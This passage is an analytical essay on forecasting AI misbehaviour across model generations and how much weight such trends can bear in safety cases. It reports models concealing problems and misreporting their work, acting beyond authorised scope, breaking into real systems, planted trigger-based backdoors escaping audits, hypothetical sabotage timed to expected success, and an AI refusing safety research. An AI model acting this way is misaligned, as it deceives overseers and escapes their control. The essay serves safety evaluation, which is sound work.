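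On this account, small experiments transfer best when researchers keep the training data fixed, tune every model thoroughly and ask which of two designs is better. The 2026 study used this approach to work out where one component of a transformer should go, a question that had once taken the field years. Exact numerical forecasts are harder because small errors in the fit grow as the curve is extended. The study relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. That evidence doesn't cover misreporting, which also depends on post-training. A developer that uses mid-sized models to study misreporting should still tune each one before concluding that a trend has broken.

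### A fast-growing part hidden in the total

A trend can also bend even if none of its causes has changed. Canale proves this for the effort needed to correct a model's bad tendencies, if that effort is a sum of several power laws. The steepest term may be too small to notice in small models but will dominate in large ones.

Take the sum N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.5, where N is model size in some convenient unit. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the two terms are straight lines with slopes 0.5 and 1.5. The slope of the total at any point is the average of these slopes, weighted by each term's share of the total.

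| N | First term | Second term | Total | Local slope | Power law fitted to N = 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.48 | 0.59 | 4.13 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 18.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 316 | 348 | 1.41 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.49 | 364 |

At N = 1 the second term makes up 1% of the total, so the slope is close to 0.5. At N = 100 the two terms are equal, and at N = 10,000 the second makes up 99%. A developer that fits a single power law to the first three sizes gets an exponent of 0.65. The fit accounts for 99% of the variation on the logarithmic scale, but its prediction at N = 10,000 is too low by a factor of 28.

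Canale shows that, in general, the local slope rises at a rate equal to the variance of the exponents, weighted by the same shares. A variance can't be negative, so the slope never falls, and a straight line fitted to small models underestimates the values for larger ones. In the example, the variance is about 0.01 at N = 1 and 0.25 at N = 100, so the curve is almost straight where models are cheap to train and bends most sharply where the data run out.

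Canale recommends reporting the slope between each pair of neighbouring sizes alongside the overall fit. Here those slopes are 0.54 and 0.76. The rise is a warning, but extending the steeper slope to N = 10,000 still gives a forecast about 15 times too low. In Canale's measurements, the slopes for risky answers rose towards 1 at the largest sizes, although the overall exponent was 0.48.

The proof holds only if every term is positive and every exponent stays fixed. If one kind of failure levels off or vanishes in large models, a fit on small ones can overestimate instead. Rates also can't follow a growing power law for long, because they can't exceed 100%. Something similar can still happen to a rate that contains two kinds of failure. Suppose the developer sorts the misreports from its 200 tasks into summaries in which the model overlooked a problem and summaries in which it noticed the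 problem and concealed it.

| Generation | Overlooked | Concealed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 1 | 120 | 60% |
| 2 | 71 | 2 | 73 | 36.5% |
| 3 | 43 | 4 | 47 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 28 | 8 | 36 | 18% |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16% |
| 6, if both trends continue | 10 | 32 | 42 | 21% |

The halving curve predicts 13.5% for the sixth generation. It has been accurate so far because it tracked the falling number of oversights, while concealment doubled every generation without affecting the total much. Both trends continue unchanged in the sixth generation, but the total turns upwards and passes the 20% limit. Concealment counts of 1, 2 and 4 would have been too small to establish a trend, but by the fourth generation the developer would have had good reason to forecast oversights and concealment separately. Concealment is also more serious, so even a correct forecast of the total would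 not have shown the more important change.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

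GPT-6.1 Astra's immediate predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, says that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests in two areas. It was less honest with users about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Jain gave no rates for either area, so we can't tell how large the change was.

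GPT-6 Astra had improved on its predecessor before GPT-6.1 Astra did worse. It received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of coding work, and OpenAI found it better at staying within its authorised scope. Anyone who predicted further improvement or no change would have been wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra. But one improvement followed by one deterioration is a short series, and OpenAI published no forecast that this result could refute.

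The earlier improvement also depended on the test, since at least one serious behaviour was already getting worse while OpenAI's overall results were improving. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

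Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from being lazy when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Training a model to persist could well make it more willing to go around an obstacle without asking, though OpenAI had not established the cause when it cancelled the release. If persistence training was the cause, the trend in one behaviour broke because the developer improved another, and a forecaster who tracked only the first would have had no warning.

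### Forecasting the model or the developer

Developers can reply that none of this should count against them because, unlike seismologists, they can change what they are forecasting. A broken trend may therefore be a sign that they have done their job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problem, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

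The reply is partly right. OpenAI's progress against hidden instructions shows that deliberate training can change a behaviour quickly, and catching a bad model before release is better than shipping it because the trend looked good. But correction can be incomplete. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This may not be the same measure on which GPT-6.1 Astra did badly, since OpenAI had revised some of its alignment tests since then. Still, honest reporting was one of the two areas that had stopped the earlier release, and it remained a weak point two months later.

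The reply also changes what the developer is forecasting. The developer could make a forecast about the model, such as that the sixth generation will misreport 13.5% of its tasks if trained with the planned recipe. Or it could make a forecast about its own process, such as that the model it finally releases will misreport no more than 20%, whatever goes wrong in training. GPT-6.1 Astra would count as a failure for a forecast of continued improvement of the first kind, but not for a forecast about released models, because OpenAI didn't release it.

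A developer might predict its models' behaviour poorly but catch every bad model before release, or predict behaviour well and release bad models anyway. It should keep separate records for its forecasts about models and its forecasts about releases, and state which record its argument uses. If a safety case is about whether to begin training, the forecast has to be about the model, since a bad model may do damage inside the company before any decision about release.

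For the process forecast, the record needs to include every rejected version, because repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. A model with a true misreporting rate of 22% has about a 27% chance of scoring 20% or lower on 200 tasks. If the developer retrains it twice without lowering its true rate, and the three results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is roughly 60%. The developer can prevent this by reserving a final set of tasks and running it once, on the version it intends to release.

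It also has to show that the correction changed the behaviour, not just the score. OpenAI has tested models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Half the prompts in each test came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so the model had to resist unfamiliar attacks too. A developer that trains against misreporting could likewise keep some kinds of task and some kinds of misreport out of training and use them for testing.

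Even a reliable process can correct only the behaviours that the developer measures. A trend in a behaviour that nobody trains against, such as concealment in the example, can therefore only be a forecast about the model.

### Telling a break from an ordinary miss

A 90% forecast interval should miss one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove that a trend has ended. Suppose the developer registers a forecast of 13.5% for the sixth generation, with a 90% interval of 8.5% to 18.5%, and the result is 21%. If the interval was sound and errors are normally distributed, a miss at least this large happens about once in 70 forecasts, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive.

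The developer can run the new model on 1,000 fresh tasks of the same kind. This removes most of the chance variation from sampling tasks, leaving a 99% interval of about 8% to 19%. If the rate is still 21%, the trend has almost certainly broken. If it falls to 17%, the first result was probably due to chance. Either way, the original forecast stays on the record as a failure, because the retest only tests whether the trend still holds.

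To find the cause, the developer can build two bridging models, one with the new post-training applied to the old base model and one with the old post-training applied to the new base model. It can then test both alongside the old and new models on the same 1,000 tasks.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 16% | 22% |
| New base model | 15% | 21% |

In this invented result, the new post-training adds six points to the rate with either base model, while the new base model makes little difference. The next step would be to remove parts of the new post-training until the rate falls. If only the model with both changes had a high rate, the cause would be an interaction between them, and neither change would have looked dangerous alone.

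The best time to run this experiment is before the full training run. The developer can make smaller bridging models, register its predictions, and find out whether the new method raises misreporting before paying for a large model. It can also test the effect of changes in the setting by giving the old model the new tools or the longer tasks. These checks take longer than extrapolating the trend, but they test the assumption behind the extrapolation.

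### When the count should restart

After a break, earlier successes are evidence about causes that no longer operate. The developer needs a rule for dropping them from the count, which it should register in advance along with its rule for which models to count. A workable version might look like this:

| Event | Effect on the count of successes |
|---|---|
| A larger model with the same recipe, within the range of earlier increases | Continues |
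| A new kind of base model or a new post-training method | Restarts, unless bridging models confirmed the old forecast |
| New tools or much longer tasks | Restarts for the new setting |
| New training aimed at the measured behaviour | Restarts |
| A result outside the 90% interval, with no break on retesting | Continues, with one failure added |
| A result that a retest confirms is outside the 99% interval, in either direction | Adds a failure, then restarts |

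The first four decisions depend only on what the developer changed, so it can make them before seeing the result and should announce them when it registers the forecast. A forecast made across a change still counts as the first in the new series.

Unexpected improvement triggers a restart just as unexpected deterioration does, because the next change could reverse it.

Suppose a developer makes five correct forecasts, misses a break in the trend, restarts its count, and then makes three more correct forecasts. If all nine forecasts count, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failure is about 43%. The bound rises to 63% with only the three forecasts since the restart, which is the fairer figure for the new trend because the first five successes came from a recipe the developer no longer uses. But the missed break must stay in the record, because it shows that the developer has failed at least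 once to anticipate the effect of a change.

Under this rule, a developer that changes its post-training method every two generations will never have more than two successes to count, and its upper bound will never fall below 78%. This is reasonable, because the developer has little evidence about how its newest recipe behaves. It could build a longer record by treating each change of recipe as one trial and forecasting the effect. Correct forecasts for five different changes would be relevant evidence that the developer can predict the effect of a sixth, though they would provide little evidence about any one curve.

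## How much weight a forecast record can bear in a safety case

A developer may want to use its record even if the record is short or has just restarted. Anthropic did this in April 2026 when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic argued in part that its earlier models had shown no sign of hidden harmful goals.

### Anthropic's continuity argument

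Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) deals with harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. Mythos Preview had wide access to Anthropic's systems, so it could in principle sabotage safety research, plant backdoors in code or poison the training data of later models. Anthropic asks separately whether the model would attempt this and whether an attempt would get past monitoring and security. The behaviour of earlier models is relevant mainly to the first question.

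Anthropic calls its reasoning a continuity argument, which means an argument that a new model is probably safe in some respect because its predecessors proved to be. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Earlier models, including the immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could not reliably hide a consistent harmful goal across heavy use.
2. If one of them had pursued such a goal, Anthropic would therefore have seen warning signs.
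3. Anthropic saw none after it deployed them.
4. So its way of developing models tends to produce models without such goals, at least when the models are broadly similar.
5. Mythos Preview is similar to its predecessors in the parts of development that matter most here.
6. So Mythos Preview probably has no such goal either.

This is a flat behavioural trend, in which every generation has produced zero warning signs and the forecast for the next is also zero. The first two steps are claims about the measuring instrument, and the fifth is the reason to think the next model will continue the trend.

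Anthropic saw the fifth step as the weak one. The gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave the argument "less overall weight" than before. It didn't say how much less, and it redacted part of the reasoning.

The remaining evidence gave Anthropic a "moderately strong" expectation that its training would not produce a model with harmful goals. Anthropic combined this with checks of the training process, an audit of the finished model and monitoring of early use inside the company. It concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt serious sabotage, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

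The rating went up even though Mythos Preview looked better aligned than any earlier Claude model. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people give it more to do with less supervision. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but each incident does three times the harm, the expected harm rises by half. So the claim in the safety case can become false even when behaviour improves as forecast.

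### How the argument changed between reports

Anthropic has been fairly careful about how far it extends this kind of argument. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and set out conditions under which its conclusions would also cover a later model. These conditions work much like a rule for when to restart the count in a forecast record. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

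In February 2026 Anthropic made a stronger version of the argument for Opus 4.6, saying the model was so similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capability that it was very unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals. The argument required a predecessor that was trained similarly, was not dramatically less capable, and had shown no serious warning signs even though many people had looked for them. Anthropic added that the argument could not establish in advance that all its future models would be safe.

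A separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 listed events that would call its safety case into doubt. One was a new model with at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning as its predecessor, or with pretraining gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. Another was an improvement in reasoning equivalent to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Anthropic thus stated in advance when its argument would stop applying, which few developers do. But the report didn't forecast how often any model would misbehave, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

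Mythos Preview followed two months later, and Anthropic described it as a larger jump in capability than most of its earlier releases. The assessment of such goals weakened from "very unlikely" to "some evidence" that the model was unlikely to have them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and the stronger, unreleased Model 2. The argument from earlier models is now one of four reasons for thinking that neither model has severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic has missed. The others come from attempts to train misaligned models deliberately, from the training process and from tests of the new models. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

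These four reasons are less independent than they look. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that many of Anthropic's claims treat the lack of evidence of misbehaviour as evidence that there was none. This works only if models can't secretly get round the company's oversight. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that if models can do this, many of its other claims fail too. Anthropic's individual claims pointed to a very low risk, but it rated the risk as "low" because it had become less certain.

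The argument is much easier to make when the new model isn't more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low partly because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. By November, Anthropic was again presenting a new model's risk as a change from an earlier assessment (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). This saves work, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over to every later model. A developer that works this way should periodically redo the whole assessment.

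### Would Anthropic have noticed?

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz objects that Opus 4.6 may have held back only because it expected to fail. If so, its clean record reflects the opportunities it had and is very weak evidence of what it would do with better ones. He also thinks Anthropic is too quick to assume that one model's traits will reappear in the next.

This is a problem for trends, as an invented example shows. Suppose every generation would sabotage its developer's research if it estimated its chance of success at above 50%. The first four generations estimate their chances at 1%, 5%, 15% and 35%, so they make no attempt, and the developer correctly forecasts zero attempts each time. The fifth estimates its chance at 60% and makes an attempt. It has the same disposition as its predecessors, but the record of correct forecasts contained no sign of the coming attempt.

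Anthropic considered this possibility and replied that models at or below the level of Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to follow such a strategy without some failures along the way. In the invented series, a fourth-generation model that overrated its chances would have tried too early and been caught. This is a good reply as long as models often misjudge their own abilities, but it gets weaker as they get better at planning. Mowshowitz mostly accepts it for now, because Anthropic examines its models in so many ways that a serious problem would probably look odd somewhere, and because the model would have to succeed on its first try.

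In July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected more generally that a test that finds no misalignment counts as evidence only if it would have detected any misalignment present. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and the tests never raise a false alarm.

| Chance that the tests would have caught it | Suspicion after a clean result |
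|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

If a test has a 10% chance of detecting a problem, a clean result is weak evidence that there is none. Repeating the test on more model generations adds little if they can all exploit the same blind spot.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's tests catch problems. Anthropic wrote in its sabotage report that the flaws it saw in released models had generally shown up in testing first, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of hard-coding the answers that a software test expects. The closest thing to an exception was that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with safety research. Anthropic missed this, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it before the release.

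Mowshowitz reports, however, that the audit in the Mythos Preview assessment failed to detect a model that Anthropic had trained to do harmful things only after a certain trigger, such as opening a memory file that it had already opened several times. Audits had succeeded in earlier tests of this kind.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) bears directly on the third step of the continuity argument. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, came to light in August in transcripts the scan had missed. It had therefore already happened when Anthropic wrote in April that it had seen no warning signs in Opus 4.6 or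 its other earlier models.

Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, so the incidents are not evidence of a hidden goal. They show, however, that a serious event could go unnoticed in Anthropic's transcripts for months, and Mowshowitz reasonably asks how sure the company can be that it would notice other things. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. For incidents of this kind, the third step is now better supported than it was in April.

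Outsiders found the next problem, which Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed these transcripts when it published its August risk report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

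Outside reviewers need to see more than a developer's conclusions to check how well it would detect misbehaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing. On those terms, reviewers can judge whether an argument is coherent, but they can't test the monitoring. METR expects different terms in future.

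The August report names eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or manageable. Mowshowitz thinks this argument deserves much weight only if the people who built the defences did not have those eight in mind, because a real threat may be one that nobody listed. A developer could get a held-out set of threats by asking outsiders to write a second list after the defences are in place.

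None of these objections shows that Mythos Preview was dangerous. Pan broadly agrees with Anthropic's conclusion on other grounds. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was right, but was less confident than the company and "getting less confident fast". The disagreement is about how much of Anthropic's confidence should be based on earlier models.

### Setting a margin from past errors

Anthropic gave its argument "less weight" without saying how much less. When a trend produces numerical forecasts, the developer can be more specific, because the errors in past forecasts indicate how far off the next one might be.

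Suppose a developer can tolerate 20 incidents per 100,000 turns of conversation. If its worst past forecast was too low by a factor of five, it should allow for the same error again and require a forecast of 20/5, or 4, at most. In general:

highest acceptable forecast = tolerable rate / largest past underestimate

| Largest past underestimate | Highest acceptable forecast per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
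| 1.5-fold | 13.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 8 |
| 5-fold | 4 |
| 21-fold | 0.95 |

The last row uses OpenAI's error on calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. With a fivefold margin, that forecast of 1.7 would have passed comfortably.

A developer should keep counting its worst forecast error, even after finding the cause, until enough new forecasts have shown that the fix works. OpenAI estimated that a perfect replay would have cut its worst error to 2.5-fold, but it made that estimate after seeing the results, so it should keep the 21-fold margin for now.

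The number of past forecasts also matters. If the next forecast is as hard as the earlier ones and the errors are independent, each error is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the next error will exceed all n earlier ones is then 1/(n + 1), which is 17% after five forecasts, 5% after 19 and 1% after 99. OpenAI's 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 count as far fewer than 20 independent errors because they share one model.

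Errors on small steps are also weak evidence about errors on large ones. Suppose a developer's forecasts are typically wrong by up to a factor of five per generation, and its new model is as big a jump as four ordinary generations. If the errors of separate steps are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is about twice that of a single step on a logarithmic scale. The fivefold margin becomes 25-fold, and the highest acceptable forecast falls from 4 to 0.8. If the errors are all in the same direction, the margin becomes 625-fold and the forecast is useless. This calculation would be one way to quantify Anthropic's discount for Mythos Preview.

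For a common behaviour such as misreporting, percentage points measure forecast error better than ratios do. In the running example, the developer's forecasts were too low by one point for the fifth generation and by 7.5 points for the sixth. To leave a 7.5-point margin below a limit of 20%, the developer would now need a forecast of 12.5% or less, and the halving curve never falls below 12%. That margin is based on only two errors, so the next error has about a one-in-three chance of being larger.

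The developer should apply the margin only to its decision, and still register the rate it expects.

### The limit for rare harms

Margins help little when a harm is so rare that nobody has seen it. Suppose a developer examines a million conversations and finds no incident. By the same arithmetic as for an unbroken run of successful forecasts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in ten million would take about 30 million conversations without an incident.

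The bound also assumes that the developer would have spotted every incident. If its monitoring catches a share s of them, the bound on n conversations becomes

3 / (s × n)

If the monitoring catches only half of incidents, a million conversations with none detected are still consistent with a rate of up to 6 incidents per million. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview hid its workarounds, or was dishonest about them, in fewer than 2 of every million outputs. That figure came from automated monitoring, so it also depends on how many incidents the monitoring misses.

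At a rate of 3 incidents per million conversations, a billion conversations a year would still include about 3,000 incidents. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for an event that kills a thousand or more people was a yearly chance of one in ten million. If each of a billion conversations a year carried an equal risk of causing such an event, that risk would have to be below 1 in 10^16 to meet that limit. Demonstrating this by observation alone would take 30 million years of conversations without such an event.

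The choice of denominator can make a record look much better than it is. Anthropic's first scan found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but the first pass of the wider search flagged fewer than 2% of transcripts for signs of internet access, and a model can't break into anyone's website without it. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had a hacking task and open internet access, and it took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't form a series, but they show why a developer should count opportunities to misbehave and not just conversations.

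A trend across model generations can't supply the missing evidence. If four models have each had no incidents in a million conversations, extending the trend gives a forecast of zero, which is no more informative than the original counts.

Developers can break a rare harm into more common steps. In its August report, Anthropic treats each kind of risk as the chance that misalignment occurs, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Suppose a model attempts sabotage at most 3 times per million conversations, and monitoring misses 1% of attempts. Sabotage would then succeed at most 3 times in 100 million conversations, which is below one in ten million.

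But the steps may not be independent. If the model makes an attempt only when it expects to go unnoticed, monitoring might miss half of the attempts, and the rate would then rise to 1.5 per million, 15 times the limit. A forecast record could support the estimate of how often the model makes an attempt, but the safety case would also need evidence from attacks in which testers try as hard as they can to get past the monitoring.

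### Matching the evidence to the decision

Makers of medical devices face a similar question about computer simulations, which are never exactly right but may be good enough for some purposes. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging these simulations. Engineers call its approach risk-informed credibility, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes much the same approach in guidance it finalised in 2023.

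The company first states the question it wants to answer and the exact role of the simulation in answering it. It then judges how much the simulation contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence (model influence) and how much harm a wrong decision could do (decision consequence). The greater these are, the stronger the evidence for the simulation must be.

For example, a company might simulate how much a blood pump damages red blood cells. If surgeons will use the pump for a few hours, and the company has also tested it with real blood on a laboratory bench, a modest check of the simulation may be enough. If the same pump will support a patient's failing heart for days, and the simulation is the main evidence that it is safe, the company needs to check the simulation much more thoroughly. The simulation is the same in both cases, so we can judge its credibility only for a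 particular use.

The company must also show that its tests are relevant to that use. A simulation that has matched bench results at one pump speed may be wrong at another, just as a forecasting method that has worked on small upgrades may fail on a large one. If the evidence is too weak, the company can improve the simulation, narrow its use, or rely on it less by adding other evidence.

Anthropic's reports already contain something like a statement of influence. For each way a model might cause serious harm, the company rates its reasons for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong. In April it rated the model's likely lack of propensity as a moderate reason for five of the six ways. For the sixth, in which the model sets up an unmonitored copy of itself, it rated the general lack of propensity as only a weak reason.

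In the earlier sabotage report, though, Anthropic called the lack of propensity a strong reason not to worry that Opus 4.6 would manipulate decisions in major governments. It found this "largely sufficient to rule out risk", and its ability to monitor such use was weak, so the claim rested almost entirely on evidence about propensity. That evidence came from the full assessment of Opus 4.6 as well as from earlier models, but it deserved the most demanding checks because the claim was so important.

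### A proposed standard for three uses of a trend

The standard proposed below applies risk-informed credibility to behavioural trends. Its thresholds are judgements, and a regulator or developer could reasonably set them higher or lower.

| | Choosing what to test | Supporting other evidence | Carrying the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A dated internal note | A public timestamp, a numbered list of all forecasts and a restart rule | The same, with an independent body holding the forecast and running the test |
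| Instrument checks | The same tasks and grader, with any change noted | Old and new models run on the same test; human-checked cases from the newest model; evaluation awareness reported | The same, plus agreement with real use in earlier generations and a blind test with planted misbehaviour |
| Generations | Two measured; no correct forecasts needed | Three correct forecasts in a row since the last restart, including one of a large change | 19 independent scored forecasts, with a next step no larger than the earlier ones |
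| Margin | None | The largest past underestimate | The largest past underestimate, with an allowance for incidents that monitoring misses |

A trend needs little support if the developer uses it only to decide what to test. In the misreporting example, the number of concealed problems doubled in each generation while the total fell. That's reason enough to write more tasks designed to elicit concealment, and if the trend turns out to be a fluke, the developer has wasted only a few days. But if the developer drops a test because the trend looks good, the trend is the only evidence about that behaviour, and it has to meet the requirements for supporting a safety claim by itself.

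A trend used to support other evidence should have a record that includes some predictions that could easily have failed. If the intervals are narrow enough that a useless method would hit them only 30% of the time, three independent successes multiply the odds that the method works by about 32. This is useful alongside a direct test of the new model, but three successes are too few to rule out a high failure rate. At least one of the successes should involve a change large enough that a forecast of "no change" would have missed it.

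A trend carries the claim when the decision depends on it. The margin requires 19 forecasts because the chance that the next error exceeds all the earlier ones is then 5%. That 5% is an average, so a developer that wants 95% confidence in its success rate would need 59 forecasts. In the blind test, an independent team hides known cases of misbehaviour among ordinary transcripts and the developer tries to find them. The test answers Pan's objection by measuring the developer's detection rate. If the developer finds 45 of 50 cases, it can use a detection rate somewhat below 90% in its calculations.

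If a mistake would cause irreversible harm, a trend should meet the requirements of the next column to the right, and it should never carry the claim. Few developers could meet the requirements for carrying a claim today. The first use to qualify might be a narrow one, such as forecasting a frequent, harmless error in a product with monthly updates, where forecasts accumulate quickly and users can correct mistakes.

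Under this proposal, the developer in the running example could use its trend only to choose tests, because it has one correct forecast and one clear miss. Anthropic could likewise use its continuity argument for Mythos Preview only to choose tests. Because some of the possible harms were irreversible, the argument would have to meet the requirements for carrying a claim even if it were used only as support. It had no scored forecasts, and the audit behind it had missed a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic's conclusion could still stand, but it would have to rest on the audit, the training checks and the early use of Mythos Preview itself, which already made up most of the case.

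Developers won't always know how much a trend is influencing their decision. They can check by deleting it from the safety case and seeing whether the decision changes. The fifth generation misreported 16% of its 200 tasks, against a limit of 20%. At 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 21%, so the test alone doesn't quite support release. If the developer approves the model because the trend also predicted about 15%, the claim depends on the trend, even if the safety case lists it as supporting evidence. Running 1,000 tasks would be better than relying on the trend. If the model still misreported 16%, the upper bound would be about 18%, and the developer could leave the trend out.

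This remedy isn't available before training, when there is no model to test and a trend may be the main evidence about how the model will behave. The developer can still make less depend on the forecast by approving one step at a time. It might accept the trend as support for starting the training run, but require direct tests partway through and again before wide internal use. When early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely.
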